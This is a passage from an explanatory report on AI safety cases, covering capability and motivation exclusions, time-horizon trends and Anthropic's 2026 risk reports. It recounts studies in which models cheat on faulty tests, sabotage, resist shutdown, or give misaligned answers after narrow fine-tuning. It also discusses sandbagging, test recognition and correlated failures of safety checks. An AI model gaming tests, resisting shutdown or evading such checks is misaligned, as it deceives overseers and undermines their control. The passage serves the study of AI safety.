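The doubling time is more certain than the current time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If systems can already do 92-hour tasks instead of 40-hour ones, the two-month claim will stop holding in about 6.5 months instead of 10.8.

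The doubling time could still change. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast on a set of benchmarks since October 2025. METR thinks AI probably drove much of the increase but found no decisive evidence. Benchmark scores aren't task lengths, but a similar speedup in the growth of task length would cut 21 months to about 11.

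Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Extrapolating from a trend that includes the easy stretch may overestimate the speed of later progress. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling, as the formula assumes, but nobody has much data on tasks lasting months.

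The largest uncertainty is which tasks to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23 per cent in March. That rate suggests a 50 per cent horizon of perhaps two and a half hours for this work, far below METR's 40 hours. A two-month task is seven doublings from two and a half hours, so the claim would last about 25 months at the fastest rate and more than four years at the slowest.

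Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from the same OpenAI data that extrapolations of METR's trend greatly overstate what AI can do at work. Naam compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time. The extrapolation gives 26.7 hours on METR's scale for the best systems in September, while Naam's central estimate for work inside OpenAI is about 12 minutes, a 133-fold difference. Naam also finds that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implies.

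The comparison is weaker than the ratio of 133 suggests, because Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a general index of AI ability and METR did not measure it. METR also agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, since they are self-contained and a program can check the answers. Epoch AI notes that recent acceleration has been concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because answers are easy to check. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Results varied widely even within OpenAI's research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

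The right starting length depends on the harm. Breaking into a network resembles METR's tasks, since an attacker can see at once whether a piece of code works, and repeated failure may have few consequences. Gaining influence inside a company over a year depends on judging people, and the results come slowly. A developer could reasonably expect a claim that excludes gaining influence to hold for longer, but would need evidence from similarly messy tasks.

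### When capability tests run out

A capability test becomes less useful once systems can do nearly everything in it. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A system that could do 30-hour tasks and one that could do 300-hour tasks would both have passed almost all the tasks METR had at the time, so their scores would have been nearly the same.

Results near the top of the range also depend heavily on how people analyse them. In March, METR (2026) described correcting a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. The correction lowered some by up to 20 per cent but affected earlier models less. The 12-hour estimate that surprised Cotra had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the latest rate.

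The evidence for a claim can therefore weaken while the claim is still true, if the claim's threshold is far above the longest tasks in the test. The remedy is to build longer tasks, as METR has done, but this takes a lot of work. Timing one person on each of 30 two-month projects would take five person-years before any AI system attempted them. METR already uses experts' estimates for some tasks where it has no reliable human times. The full title of Kinniment and colleagues' update also says that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

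This kind of erosion is at least easy to notice. When scores approach the maximum, testers know that the system is improving and that they need harder tasks. Motivation tests lack this warning sign, because a system that learns to recognise the test can keep behaving almost perfectly, as testers hope it will.

Capability tests lose this advantage if the system is sandbagging, because its scores may stay low while its ability grows. A developer who has not ruled out sandbagging could miss when a capability exclusion stops holding.

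### Abilities that developers want to add

A developer whose safety case depends on a system lacking long-horizon planning or situational awareness is usually also trying to improve those abilities. Developers have little reason to exclude long-horizon planning, because customers will pay more for an agent that can finish a week's work than for one that needs new instructions every hour. Situational awareness is useful too. An agent that knows its memory will be cleared overnight can leave notes for the next day, and one that knows it is working on a live database can be more careful than it would be with a copy.

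A model's abilities can also grow after release. Its time horizon depends partly on its scaffolding, and METR tries to choose suitable scaffolding before measuring. If someone later writes scaffolding that quadruples the length of task the model can do, the time horizon doubles twice at once. At the latest rate, that shortens the time a claim can be expected to hold by 7.2 months. A company can withdraw a faulty tool from its own service, but if it has publicly released the model's weights, it can't stop other people from building better tools or training the model further.

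### Whether a removed ability stays removed

One way to make a capability exclusion last is to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing documents related to biological threats from the data and training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. The models did poorly on questions that served as proxies for dangerous biological knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

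They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on texts about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing methods applied after the main training. A little training can bring out the knowledge in a model that has merely learned to refuse, because the knowledge is still there, whereas a model that never learned the subject has to be taught it.

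An attacker with enough data and money can overcome this resistance and teach a filtered model the subject. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in their context, for instance by a search tool. A developer could therefore say that such a model does not know the subject, but would need separate tests to say that it can't help with the subject when it has web access. The models were also small by current standards, and a stronger one might work out more of the missing material from general biology.

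General planning would be much harder to filter out than specialist knowledge about a virus, which sits in a fairly small number of documents that a classifier can recognise by their words. Planning appears in recipes, novels, legal advice, travel guides and the revision history of almost every program, so removing every example would remove most of what makes a model useful. Even a model that had read no plans could later learn to make them through reinforcement learning, which doesn't require written examples.

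Situational awareness falls in between. Developers could filter out documents about how companies train and test AI systems, much as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology. But an agent also learns about its situation from its instructions, its files and the errors its tools return, and it needs many of these to do its work.

### Why greater ability need not bring worse motives

There is no equivalent formula for motives. An AI system can get better at long tasks without acquiring a goal of gaining power, just as a locksmith can learn to open a new kind of lock without becoming more willing to rob anyone. PropensityBench found only a weak correlation between general ability and the use of forbidden tools.

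Greater ability can change how a system acts on its existing motives. Carlsmith argued that modest goals may be enough for power-seeking once power is easy to gain, so a claim that a system "does not take resources its task does not need" could become false without any change in its goals. A developer who tested a motivation exclusion on a weak system should therefore repeat the tests on a stronger one, even if nothing suggests that its goals have changed.

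### Narrow training with broad effects

Motives can also change directly, sometimes after training that seems to have little to do with them. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

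This effect depended on the apparent purpose of the code. When the researchers changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer-security class, training on the same code did not produce it. This suggests that the original model had learned how to write bad code and also something about the kind of assistant that would secretly write it. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when a certain phrase was present. That model gave misaligned answers mostly when the phrase appeared, so a tester who didn't know it would have found little wrong.

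Training on cheating can have a similar effect. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) describes models trained to exploit flawed scoring on harmless tasks such as writing poems. One of them, GPT-4.1, later talked about setting up a dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) came closer to ordinary practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on actual Anthropic coding environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, it behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent, so a developer who relied on the chat tests would have thought the problem was solved.

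These changes can be prevented and reversed. MacDiarmid and colleagues largely prevented the wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, so that cheating no longer implied being the kind of system that breaks rules. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, restored good behaviour in a misaligned model by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples. This is reassuring for a developer who notices the fault, but it also means that a small amount of training can change a model's tendencies in either direction, and a customer may do that training without the developer's tests.

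### Rewards for long-term success

Training systems to do longer tasks may also affect their motives. Cohen and colleagues warned that rewarding an agent over a long period gives it a reason to escape human control, and training could turn that reason into a habit. If an agent that runs a simulated shop for a year earns more when it persuades the owner not to interfere, training will strengthen that behaviour, even though nobody told it to resist the owner.

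There is less evidence for this than for emergent misalignment, partly because developers can't yet train systems this way very often. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is slow to confirm. Most of this pressure may therefore be yet to come, and good results from models trained on tasks lasting hours would be weak evidence about models trained on tasks lasting months.

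### Cheating that spreads between agents

A system's behaviour can also change without any training, because of what the agents around it do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code to fit them, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the faulty test, or cheat by making its code return the wrong answer that the test expected.

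Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Agents in teams of 4 and 16 could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, with each entry marked as accepted or rejected. In the first round the record was empty, but 33 per cent of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among single agents who received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents who had an empty record and did not receive the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

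Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. One example was usually enough to lead an agent to cheat. GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9 per cent with no accepted cheat in view to 86 per cent with one and 94 per cent with three.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still copied the approach. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and that the code also shows them a method that passes when every honest attempt has failed. Agents can still learn that method from a cheat that was rejected.

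Warnings worked better when they came early. In one experiment, a single cheater in the record led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number fell to 12 when an honest teammate posted a warning, and to 2 with two warnings. But after the system had accepted a cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

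The cheating carried over to new work, but only to a limited extent. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The experiments show that testing an agent alone can badly underestimate how often it will break a rule in a team. They don't show a lasting change in the models, whose weights stayed fixed throughout.

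The results may not apply equally to all models. About 16,000 of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so one model's behavior is a poor guide to how the same company's next model will behave.

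An agent can also cheat without having ambitious goals. One that fits its code to a faulty test may only want its work accepted, and none of Vaid's experiments offered agents money, influence or a way to avoid shutdown. The study refutes a claim that these agents "follow the rules of their task when working in teams", but it doesn't show whether they have ambitious goals or whether such goals could spread in the same way.

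### Expiry dates and reasons to retest

A cautious developer can set the expiry date of a capability exclusion by assuming the shortest plausible doubling time and the longest plausible present task length. Suppose a developer claims at the start of December 2026 that its newest system completes fewer than half of software projects lasting two months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months and a present task length of 92 hours, which allows for possible error in the human times, the claim should expire in the middle of June 2027. It would expire sooner if it permitted a lower success rate. Retests need to start well before the expiry date because METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation, even when the tasks already exist.

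A developer can't calculate an expiry date for a motivation exclusion, because there is no growth rate to calculate it from. The developer has to choose the date by judgement, but a fixed date is still useful because users, tasks and neighbouring agents change even when the model doesn't. Events matter more than the date, and the table lists some that should prompt an earlier retest of either kind of exclusion.

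| Event | Capability exclusion | Motivation exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| New tools, memory or longer sessions | Retest with the additions | Retest if they create new opportunities to do harm |
| Further training, including by a customer | Retest the excluded ability | Retest broadly, including on subjects unrelated to the training |
| Other agents' work becomes visible to the system | Test the whole team on the task | Test with both honest and cheating teammates |
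| Someone publishes a better way to draw out abilities | Retest with the new method | Retest if it makes a harmful act newly possible |
| Scores approach the top of the test | Build harder tasks and bring the expiry date forward | Check whether the system recognises the tests |
| The system misbehaves in real use | Check whether it did something it had failed to do in tests | Suspend the claim until testers can explain the act |

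Retraining needs the strictest rule. A customer may finish fine-tuning a model on a few thousand examples in an afternoon, and the misaligned answers Betley and colleagues found were on subjects the customer would have no reason to test. A developer can require new tests before the altered model is used, or state that the motivation exclusion covers only the original model.

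## What combining the two exclusions covers and what it leaves out

A developer may want to rely on both exclusions, so that if one fails, the other still protects people. How much using both helps depends on which part of the risk each exclusion reduces and on whether the two tend to fail together.

### Where each exclusion enters the risk

Balesni and colleagues break the risk from scheming (covertly pursuing unintended goals) into three chances multiplied together:

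P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme if it can) × P(harm follows if it schemes)

If a developer puts these chances at 50, 10 and 20 per cent, the risk is their product, 1 per cent. Halving any one of them halves the risk, and bringing any one close to zero makes the risk small. Balesni and colleagues warn that current methods would very likely produce miscalibrated numbers, so they use the formula mainly to organise an argument.

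A capability exclusion can lower either the chance that a system schemes or the chance that its scheming causes serious harm. The developer can argue that the system can't scheme because it knows too little about its situation or can't work out how to get around its overseers. Or they can argue that even a scheming system would lack the skills, such as hacking or sabotaging safety research, to do serious harm. Monitoring and containment also lower the chance that scheming leads to harm, but by stopping a system that may have those skills.

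A motivation exclusion lowers the chance that a system will scheme if it can. This condition limits the evidence a developer can use, because good behaviour from a model too weak to scheme shows little about what a model able to scheme would do.

In 2024, Balesni and colleagues proposed using evidence about an AI's motives only to support a safety case that rested mainly on what the AI was unable to do or on outside controls. They called the science of arguments from motives "too nascent" for a larger role, and saw little agreement on how to make a strong one or whether that was possible.

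One test is to give the system tempting opportunities to misbehave and see whether it takes them. Even if the system can't recognise these tests, passing them doesn't show that it will behave well in use. It might believe that an opportunity was real but too risky, and wait for a better one, such as a message from other AI systems that were ready to join it. It might also act on only one good opportunity in 10,000, chosen at random. A thousand tests would catch such a system less than 10 per cent of the time, but if it met a million opportunities in use, it would act on about a hundred of them.

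The other approach is to find out which features of training tend to produce signs of scheming, and then train the final model without those features. Researchers would have to check most of the features that could matter, and show that a model without the signs is unlikely to scheme. Both approaches also assume that nobody modifies the model afterwards, which is a large assumption given how little fine-tuning it took to produce emergent misalignment.

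### The order in which developers may need the arguments

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) expect developers to rely more on motives as AI systems improve. They compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who can't walk (inability), is in jail (control), or is firmly committed to obeying the law (trustworthiness). The owner could also hire a security service and take its manager's word that the diamond is safe (deference). For AI, deference means relying on the judgement of AI advisers that have already earned trust.

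Clymer and colleagues predict that developers will rely mostly on inability at first, then on control, then on trustworthiness, and eventually on deference. They rate tests of dangerous capabilities as practical and potentially very strong evidence, but weak in "scalability", meaning how well an argument works for more powerful systems. An AI system that could do half of a large economy's mental work, by value, would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities, such as earning enough money online to keep copies of itself running. Some arguments from trustworthiness could cover much stronger systems, but most need research advances first.

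The two papers, which share Joshua Clymer as an author, are compatible. Balesni and colleagues describe which arguments could be convincing in 2024, and Clymer and colleagues describe which ones developers will need later. However, developers may become unable to rule out dangerous capabilities before anyone can make a strong case that a model lacks dangerous motives. They would have to depend on outside controls in the meantime.

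### Four combinations of ability and motive

For a harm that requires both an ability and a motive, there are four possibilities.

| | Would not do it | Would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot do it | Harmless now, and still harmless if it gains the ability but keeps its motives | Harmless now, but dangerous once it gains the ability |
| Can do it | Harmless until training or circumstances change its motives | Dangerous unless outside controls stop it |

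A good capability test can show that a system belongs in the top row, but not which column. A system that cannot do the harm but would if it could will pass the test, and the developer will be correct to call it incapable. The danger comes when someone connects it to better tools, or when the developer trains a stronger successor in much the same way.

Suppose a system tries to seize extra computing power at one opportunity in 100, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. It therefore gets the computing power at one opportunity in 100,000. If its successor tries just as often but succeeds half the time, it gets the computing power at one opportunity in 200. The risk is 500 times higher, although the successor is no more inclined to try. A developer who measured only successful attempts would have seen almost nothing wrong with the earlier model.

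Testing the motives of a system that can't yet do harm is therefore worthwhile, even though a good result provides little evidence about its successors. A bad result is a useful warning, and it comes while the system may still be too weak to hide what it is doing and before its attempts at harm can succeed.

### Similar ability, different propensity

In *VirtualCrime*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured ability and propensity in the same experiment. They told eight language models to carry out crimes such as theft, kidnapping and starting a prison riot in a text-based simulation. Each model directed a team of up to four, saw only what the team could see, and had at most 60 turns. Another language model judged how likely each action was to work, and simulated guards and police tried to stop the crime. Each model attempted all 40 tasks three times. Human players solved 19 of the 40,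 so many of the tasks were hard but possible.

The researchers measured ability by the average chance that an action would at least partly succeed, taking the median across four judging models. They measured propensity by "over-harm", the percentage of runs in which a model used more force or did more damage than the crime required. Attacking a guard during a theft would count, because a theft requires no force.

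Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same success rate per action, at 85.2 and 84.2 per cent. But Haiku did excessive harm in 18.3 per cent of its runs and Sonnet in 5 per cent, a statistically significant difference. Across all eight models, success per action had almost no correlation with excessive harm (−0.02). DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest success rate per action, at 73.4 per cent, and the highest rate of excessive harm, at 23.3 per cent, so choosing the model with the lowest success rate would not have avoided excessive harm.

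Tang and colleagues conclude that choosing a model for its low capability score leaves its propensity intact, and that later training or better supporting software could easily make that propensity dangerous. They infer this from the lack of correlation and did not strengthen a weak model to test it.

The two Claude models also differed more than their success per action suggests. Haiku completed the whole crime in 62.2 per cent of runs and Sonnet in only 14.2 per cent. A model that makes less progress may have fewer occasions for violence, which could explain part of Sonnet's lower rate of over-harm. This is unlikely to explain the differences among all eight models. The rank correlation between completing crimes and over-harm, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.33, which is weak evidence of a link with only eight models.

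The researchers also gave the models their criminal goals and told them they were in a simulation. The results therefore concern how much harm a model does in pursuing an assigned crime. They don't show whether any of the models would commit a crime unasked.

### Whether two checks multiply

Suppose a capability check wrongly clears 10 per cent of the systems that both can and would do some serious harm, and a motivation check also wrongly clears 10 per cent of them. If the errors are independent, both checks miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, of these systems.

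But the errors may have a common cause, as with the two inabilities in DeepMind's safety case. A model that recognises tests could deliberately fail the hacking exercise and also leave every planted password alone. Suppose this defeats both checks for 5 per cent of dangerous systems, and each check still misses 10 per cent overall. Let *x* be the chance that a given check misses one of the other 95 per cent. Then

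0.05 + 0.95*x* = 0.10, so *x* ≈ 0.0526.

If the remaining errors are independent, the chance that both checks miss a dangerous system is

0.05 + 0.95*x*² ≈ 0.05 + 0.0026 = 0.0526, or about 5.3 per cent.

This is more than five times the figure for independent errors, although neither check is less accurate on its own. Clymer and colleagues give the general rule for combining such probabilities, P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B). Here, a system that has got past one check has a 53 per cent chance of getting past the other, compared with 10 per cent if the errors were independent.

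Adding a third check with the same weakness would barely help. The chance that all three miss is 0.05 + 0.95*x*³, which is still about 5 per cent. If the testers instead kept two checks but cut from 5 to 1 per cent the share of systems that defeat both by recognising tests, the chance that both miss would fall to about 1.3 per cent.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows the same effect with ten safety techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail together 10 per cent of the time, so using ten techniques is no safer than using one.

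Dung and Mai then examined seven proposed techniques for making AI safe and seven conditions that could defeat them. Three techniques that are easy to add to current training shared almost all of their weaknesses. Two of these train a model on human or AI feedback, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory and did not examine capability or motivation tests, but their reasoning applies to those too. A less accurate check that fails for different reasons from the existing one can be more useful than an accurate check that fails whenever the existing one does.

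Developers can also deliberately make one exclusion depend on the other. Clymer and colleagues describe an argument that a model is not faking good behaviour because it lacks the situational awareness to do so. This is a sensible way to make behavioural tests more convincing, but it supports a claim about motives with a claim about ability. If the model turns out to have that awareness, the developer loses both the capability exclusion and much of the evidence for the motivation exclusion.

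Fine-tuning and evidence from inside the model can reduce this overlap, because neither relies on the model's cooperation. To measure the overlap, testers could plant models with both a dangerous ability and a hidden goal, and count how often both checks miss the same model. A developer who has measured only each check's separate error rate doesn't know how well the two work together.

### Requiring both or accepting either

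If a harm requires both ability and motive, correctly ruling out either one is enough to prevent it. A developer might therefore release a system whenever either check clears it, but then a mistake in either check could let a dangerous system through.

| Rule for release | Dangerous systems released, independent errors | Dangerous systems released, shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks must clear the system | 1% | 5.3% |
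| Either check is enough | 19% | 14.7% |

If the errors were independent, at least one check would wrongly clear a dangerous system 19 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9²). The shared cause lowers this to 14.7 per cent (10 + 10 − 5.3), because the two checks fail on the same systems more often. Even so, accepting either exclusion releases almost three times as many dangerous systems as requiring both.

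Requiring both exclusions has the drawback of stopping harmless systems too. A highly capable coding assistant with no unwanted goals would fail the capability check, yet this is the kind of system developers most want to sell. The requirement would also stop a system that can't do harm but would if it could. That may be wise if the developer plans to give the system more tools next month, but it is harder to justify for a small model that will never change.

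As AI capabilities grow, more of the useful systems will fail the capability check, and a developer who still requires both exclusions will have little left to release. A developer who drops that requirement loses the protection of a second check, and should ask for better evidence about motivations or stronger outside controls. Developers can also connect claims about capabilities and motivations more loosely, as Anthropic does in its 2026 risk reports.

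### Harm that neither exclusion prevents

A model can lack both dangerous capabilities and dangerous motivations and still contribute to a catastrophe, because the ability and the motive can come from elsewhere.

A person can supply the motive and the plan that a model lacks. For example, a criminal with a month-long plan could give one afternoon's work at a time to a model that has no unwanted goals and can't plan beyond an afternoon. Balesni and colleagues describe a more direct route, in which a malicious person fine-tunes a model to insert weaknesses into important software. The model doesn't need to be able to think of the plan, or even to carry it out before the fine-tuning. They suggest a developer could respond by showing that nobody has tampered with the training data, that the model couldn't do the harm even after such training, or that outside controls would catch it.

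How well a capability exclusion protects against malicious users depends on which capability is excluded. Excluding long-horizon planning or situational awareness gives little protection, because the user can plan and already knows the situation. Excluding a harmful skill, such as writing code that breaks into a bank, protects against a malicious user as well as a malicious model. Excluding dangerous motivations helps less against a malicious user, because the model may simply be obeying that user.

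Other AI systems can supply the missing ability. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies attackers who split a task between two models. A strong model that refuses malicious requests does the parts that are difficult but look innocent, and a weaker model that refuses less often does the parts that are malicious but easy. Combining the models produced hacking scripts, code with security flaws, explicit images and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model alone. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model could enable misuse without ever producing anything malicious.

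Neither model in such a pair would look dangerous in the table of four combinations, because the strong one lacks the motivation to do the harm and the weak one lacks the capability. Together they have both, just as a neighbour who wants to break in but can't pick locks could ask an honest locksmith to explain, supposedly for a hobby, how one particular lock works.

Many copies of one model can also do things that a single copy can't, and tests of a single copy don't cover these. Clymer and colleagues give the example of AI systems that could not develop a biological weapon individually but might do so by sharing what each had learned. They suggest measuring how the quality of such research changes as the number of systems grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000. They also describe how large groups could do harm by acting at the same moment, such as by launching many cyberattacks before anyone can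 respond or refusing to run a power grid.

Accidents can also happen without exceptional ability or a bad motive, as the faulty updates at CrowdStrike and Knight Capital showed. Ruling out harmful goals doesn't make such mistakes less likely, and ruling out advanced abilities may make them more likely.

### Scientist AI, a design without goals

The exclusions described so far are claims that developers test after training a system. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes building a system to lack the dangerous properties from the start. The system, called Scientist AI, would explain observations and estimate probabilities but would not act. It would have "no built-in situational awareness and no persistent goals".

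One part of the system, the world model, proposes theories that could explain the data. The other, the inference machine, calculates the probability that a given answer to a question is true. It averages over all the plausible theories, giving more weight to those that are simpler and fit the data better. If two theories are equally good and only one predicts that a new drug is dangerous, the inference machine gives a substantial probability of danger, where an ordinary model might settle on the theory that predicts no danger.

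Bengio and colleagues name three "pillars" of agency: intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. They claim that removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI system. Scientist AI is intelligent but has no goals and can act only by giving probabilities. Restricting two pillars provides a backup if one restriction fails.

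To prevent goals from arising, the designers would train the system towards a single correct probability for each question, given its data. A system that always gave that answer could not choose a different one for its effect on the world. The training would also never reward the system for what happened after somebody used its answers. The system would treat each sentence in its data as something a person wrote, which may or may not be true. It could then learn how people lie or seek power without learning to do the same.

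The design excludes goals more clearly than it excludes situational awareness. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), who develop the system's predictor in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, say it can forecast the effects of its own answers. To do that well, it would need some knowledge of what it is and how people use it. The protection therefore comes mainly from the predictor having no stake in the outcome and no memory between questions.

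The 2026 paper also gives a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues first sort the possible predictors into groups that score about equally well in training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins, and C is the factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider would require a predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards such coordination.

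The figures in this example are only illustrative, and the paper argues for small values without measuring them in a working system. C plays much the same role as the shared cause in the two-check calculation. If some feature of training made the system err in the same direction on many questions, dangerous predictors would be much more common than the paper assumes.

One objection is that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by running a program that repeatedly asks what someone with a certain goal should do next, carries out the answer, and reports the result. The program would supply the goal and the ability to act, and its record of earlier steps would give the system information about its situation. This would restore what the designers had left out without changing the system itself.

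Bengio and colleagues raised this objection themselves in 2025. They propose that a second copy of Scientist AI should estimate the probability that a question or answer would lead to harm, and that the system should withhold the answer if the probability is too high. They add that security measures and laws would also be necessary, because technical solutions alone can't deal with misuse. This reply is reasonable for a system that stays on a careful company's servers, but much weaker if someone steals the system and removes the second copy. In the three-part formula, the protection now depends on the controls around the system instead of its motives.

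The 2026 paper states that its guarantees concern goals that arise inside the predictor and do not prevent people from using it as part of an agent. The paper leaves out deliberate misuse, the safety of agents built on the predictor, groups of predictors that interact, and mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Almost the same gaps remain when both exclusions hold for an ordinary model.

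More recently, *AI Safety* (2026) placed the predictor inside a larger system that includes an agent. For instance, the agent might propose installing a software patch, and the predictor would forecast the likely consequences. *AI Safety* presents the predictor as a complement to independent verification and operational controls, which suggests that it isn't meant to make the whole system safe by itself.

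Dung and Mai doubt that Scientist AI would be enough to ensure safety, even if nobody built an agent around it. A superintelligent chatbot without goals might still manipulate people or help someone misuse it, and goals might emerge in any sufficiently capable system. They also expect Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would give companies a strong incentive to use something else. They still consider it promising because it avoids many of the weaknesses that current methods share. They suggest that publicly funded projects may be better placed than companies to bear the cost.

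## A combined claim in use: Anthropic's risk reports of 2026

In its risk reports, Anthropic uses both exclusions to argue that models already in use inside the company are safe enough. The company has applied the argument to a series of increasingly capable models, so the reports show which claims it could keep and which it had to weaken or drop.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, assesses the risk of *sabotage*, which it defines as an AI model with powerful access inside an organisation tampering with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model that helps with safety research might falsify results so that the company trusts a safeguard that doesn't work. No human has to intend this, so Anthropic can argue both that the model couldn't do it and that it wouldn't.

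The model's motives matter less when the danger is a person who wants a biological weapon. In its wider February risk report, Anthropic relied on a judgement that Opus 4.6 was not yet capable enough to help such a person develop a novel one.

### Four claims about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic (2025) first tried this kind of argument in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, and concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also argued that the conclusion would apply to later models within a stated scope. Anthropic later promised a new report for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that complying with its safety policy would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities". Anthropic therefore turned to the broader argument partly because it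 found it hard to rule out dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic distinguishes two forms of misalignment. A model with a *coherent misaligned goal* pursues it across very different situations and tries to keep people from discovering it. In *context-dependent misalignment*, a model takes on a dangerous goal only in some narrow set of situations, and elsewhere does nothing to further the goal or hide it. The February report makes four claims:

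1. Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous coherent goals.
2. Anthropic's tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
4. Opus 4.6 has limited ability to reason without leaving a visible trace and to carry out complex long-term plans, so it would find ambitious harm very difficult with the company's safeguards in place.

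Claims 1 and 2 are about motives, and claims 3 and 4 are about abilities. Anthropic thought none of the first three was enough on its own to rule out dangerous coherent goals, but it concluded from all three together that such goals were very unlikely.

### Screening the training tasks

Anthropic based claim 1 partly on experience with the previous model, Opus 4.5. People had used it widely, sometimes for important work, and Anthropic had seen no sign that it was pursuing a hidden goal. Opus 4.6 was similar to it in training and ability. Anthropic acknowledged that this reasoning works only when the earlier model is similar and not dramatically less capable.

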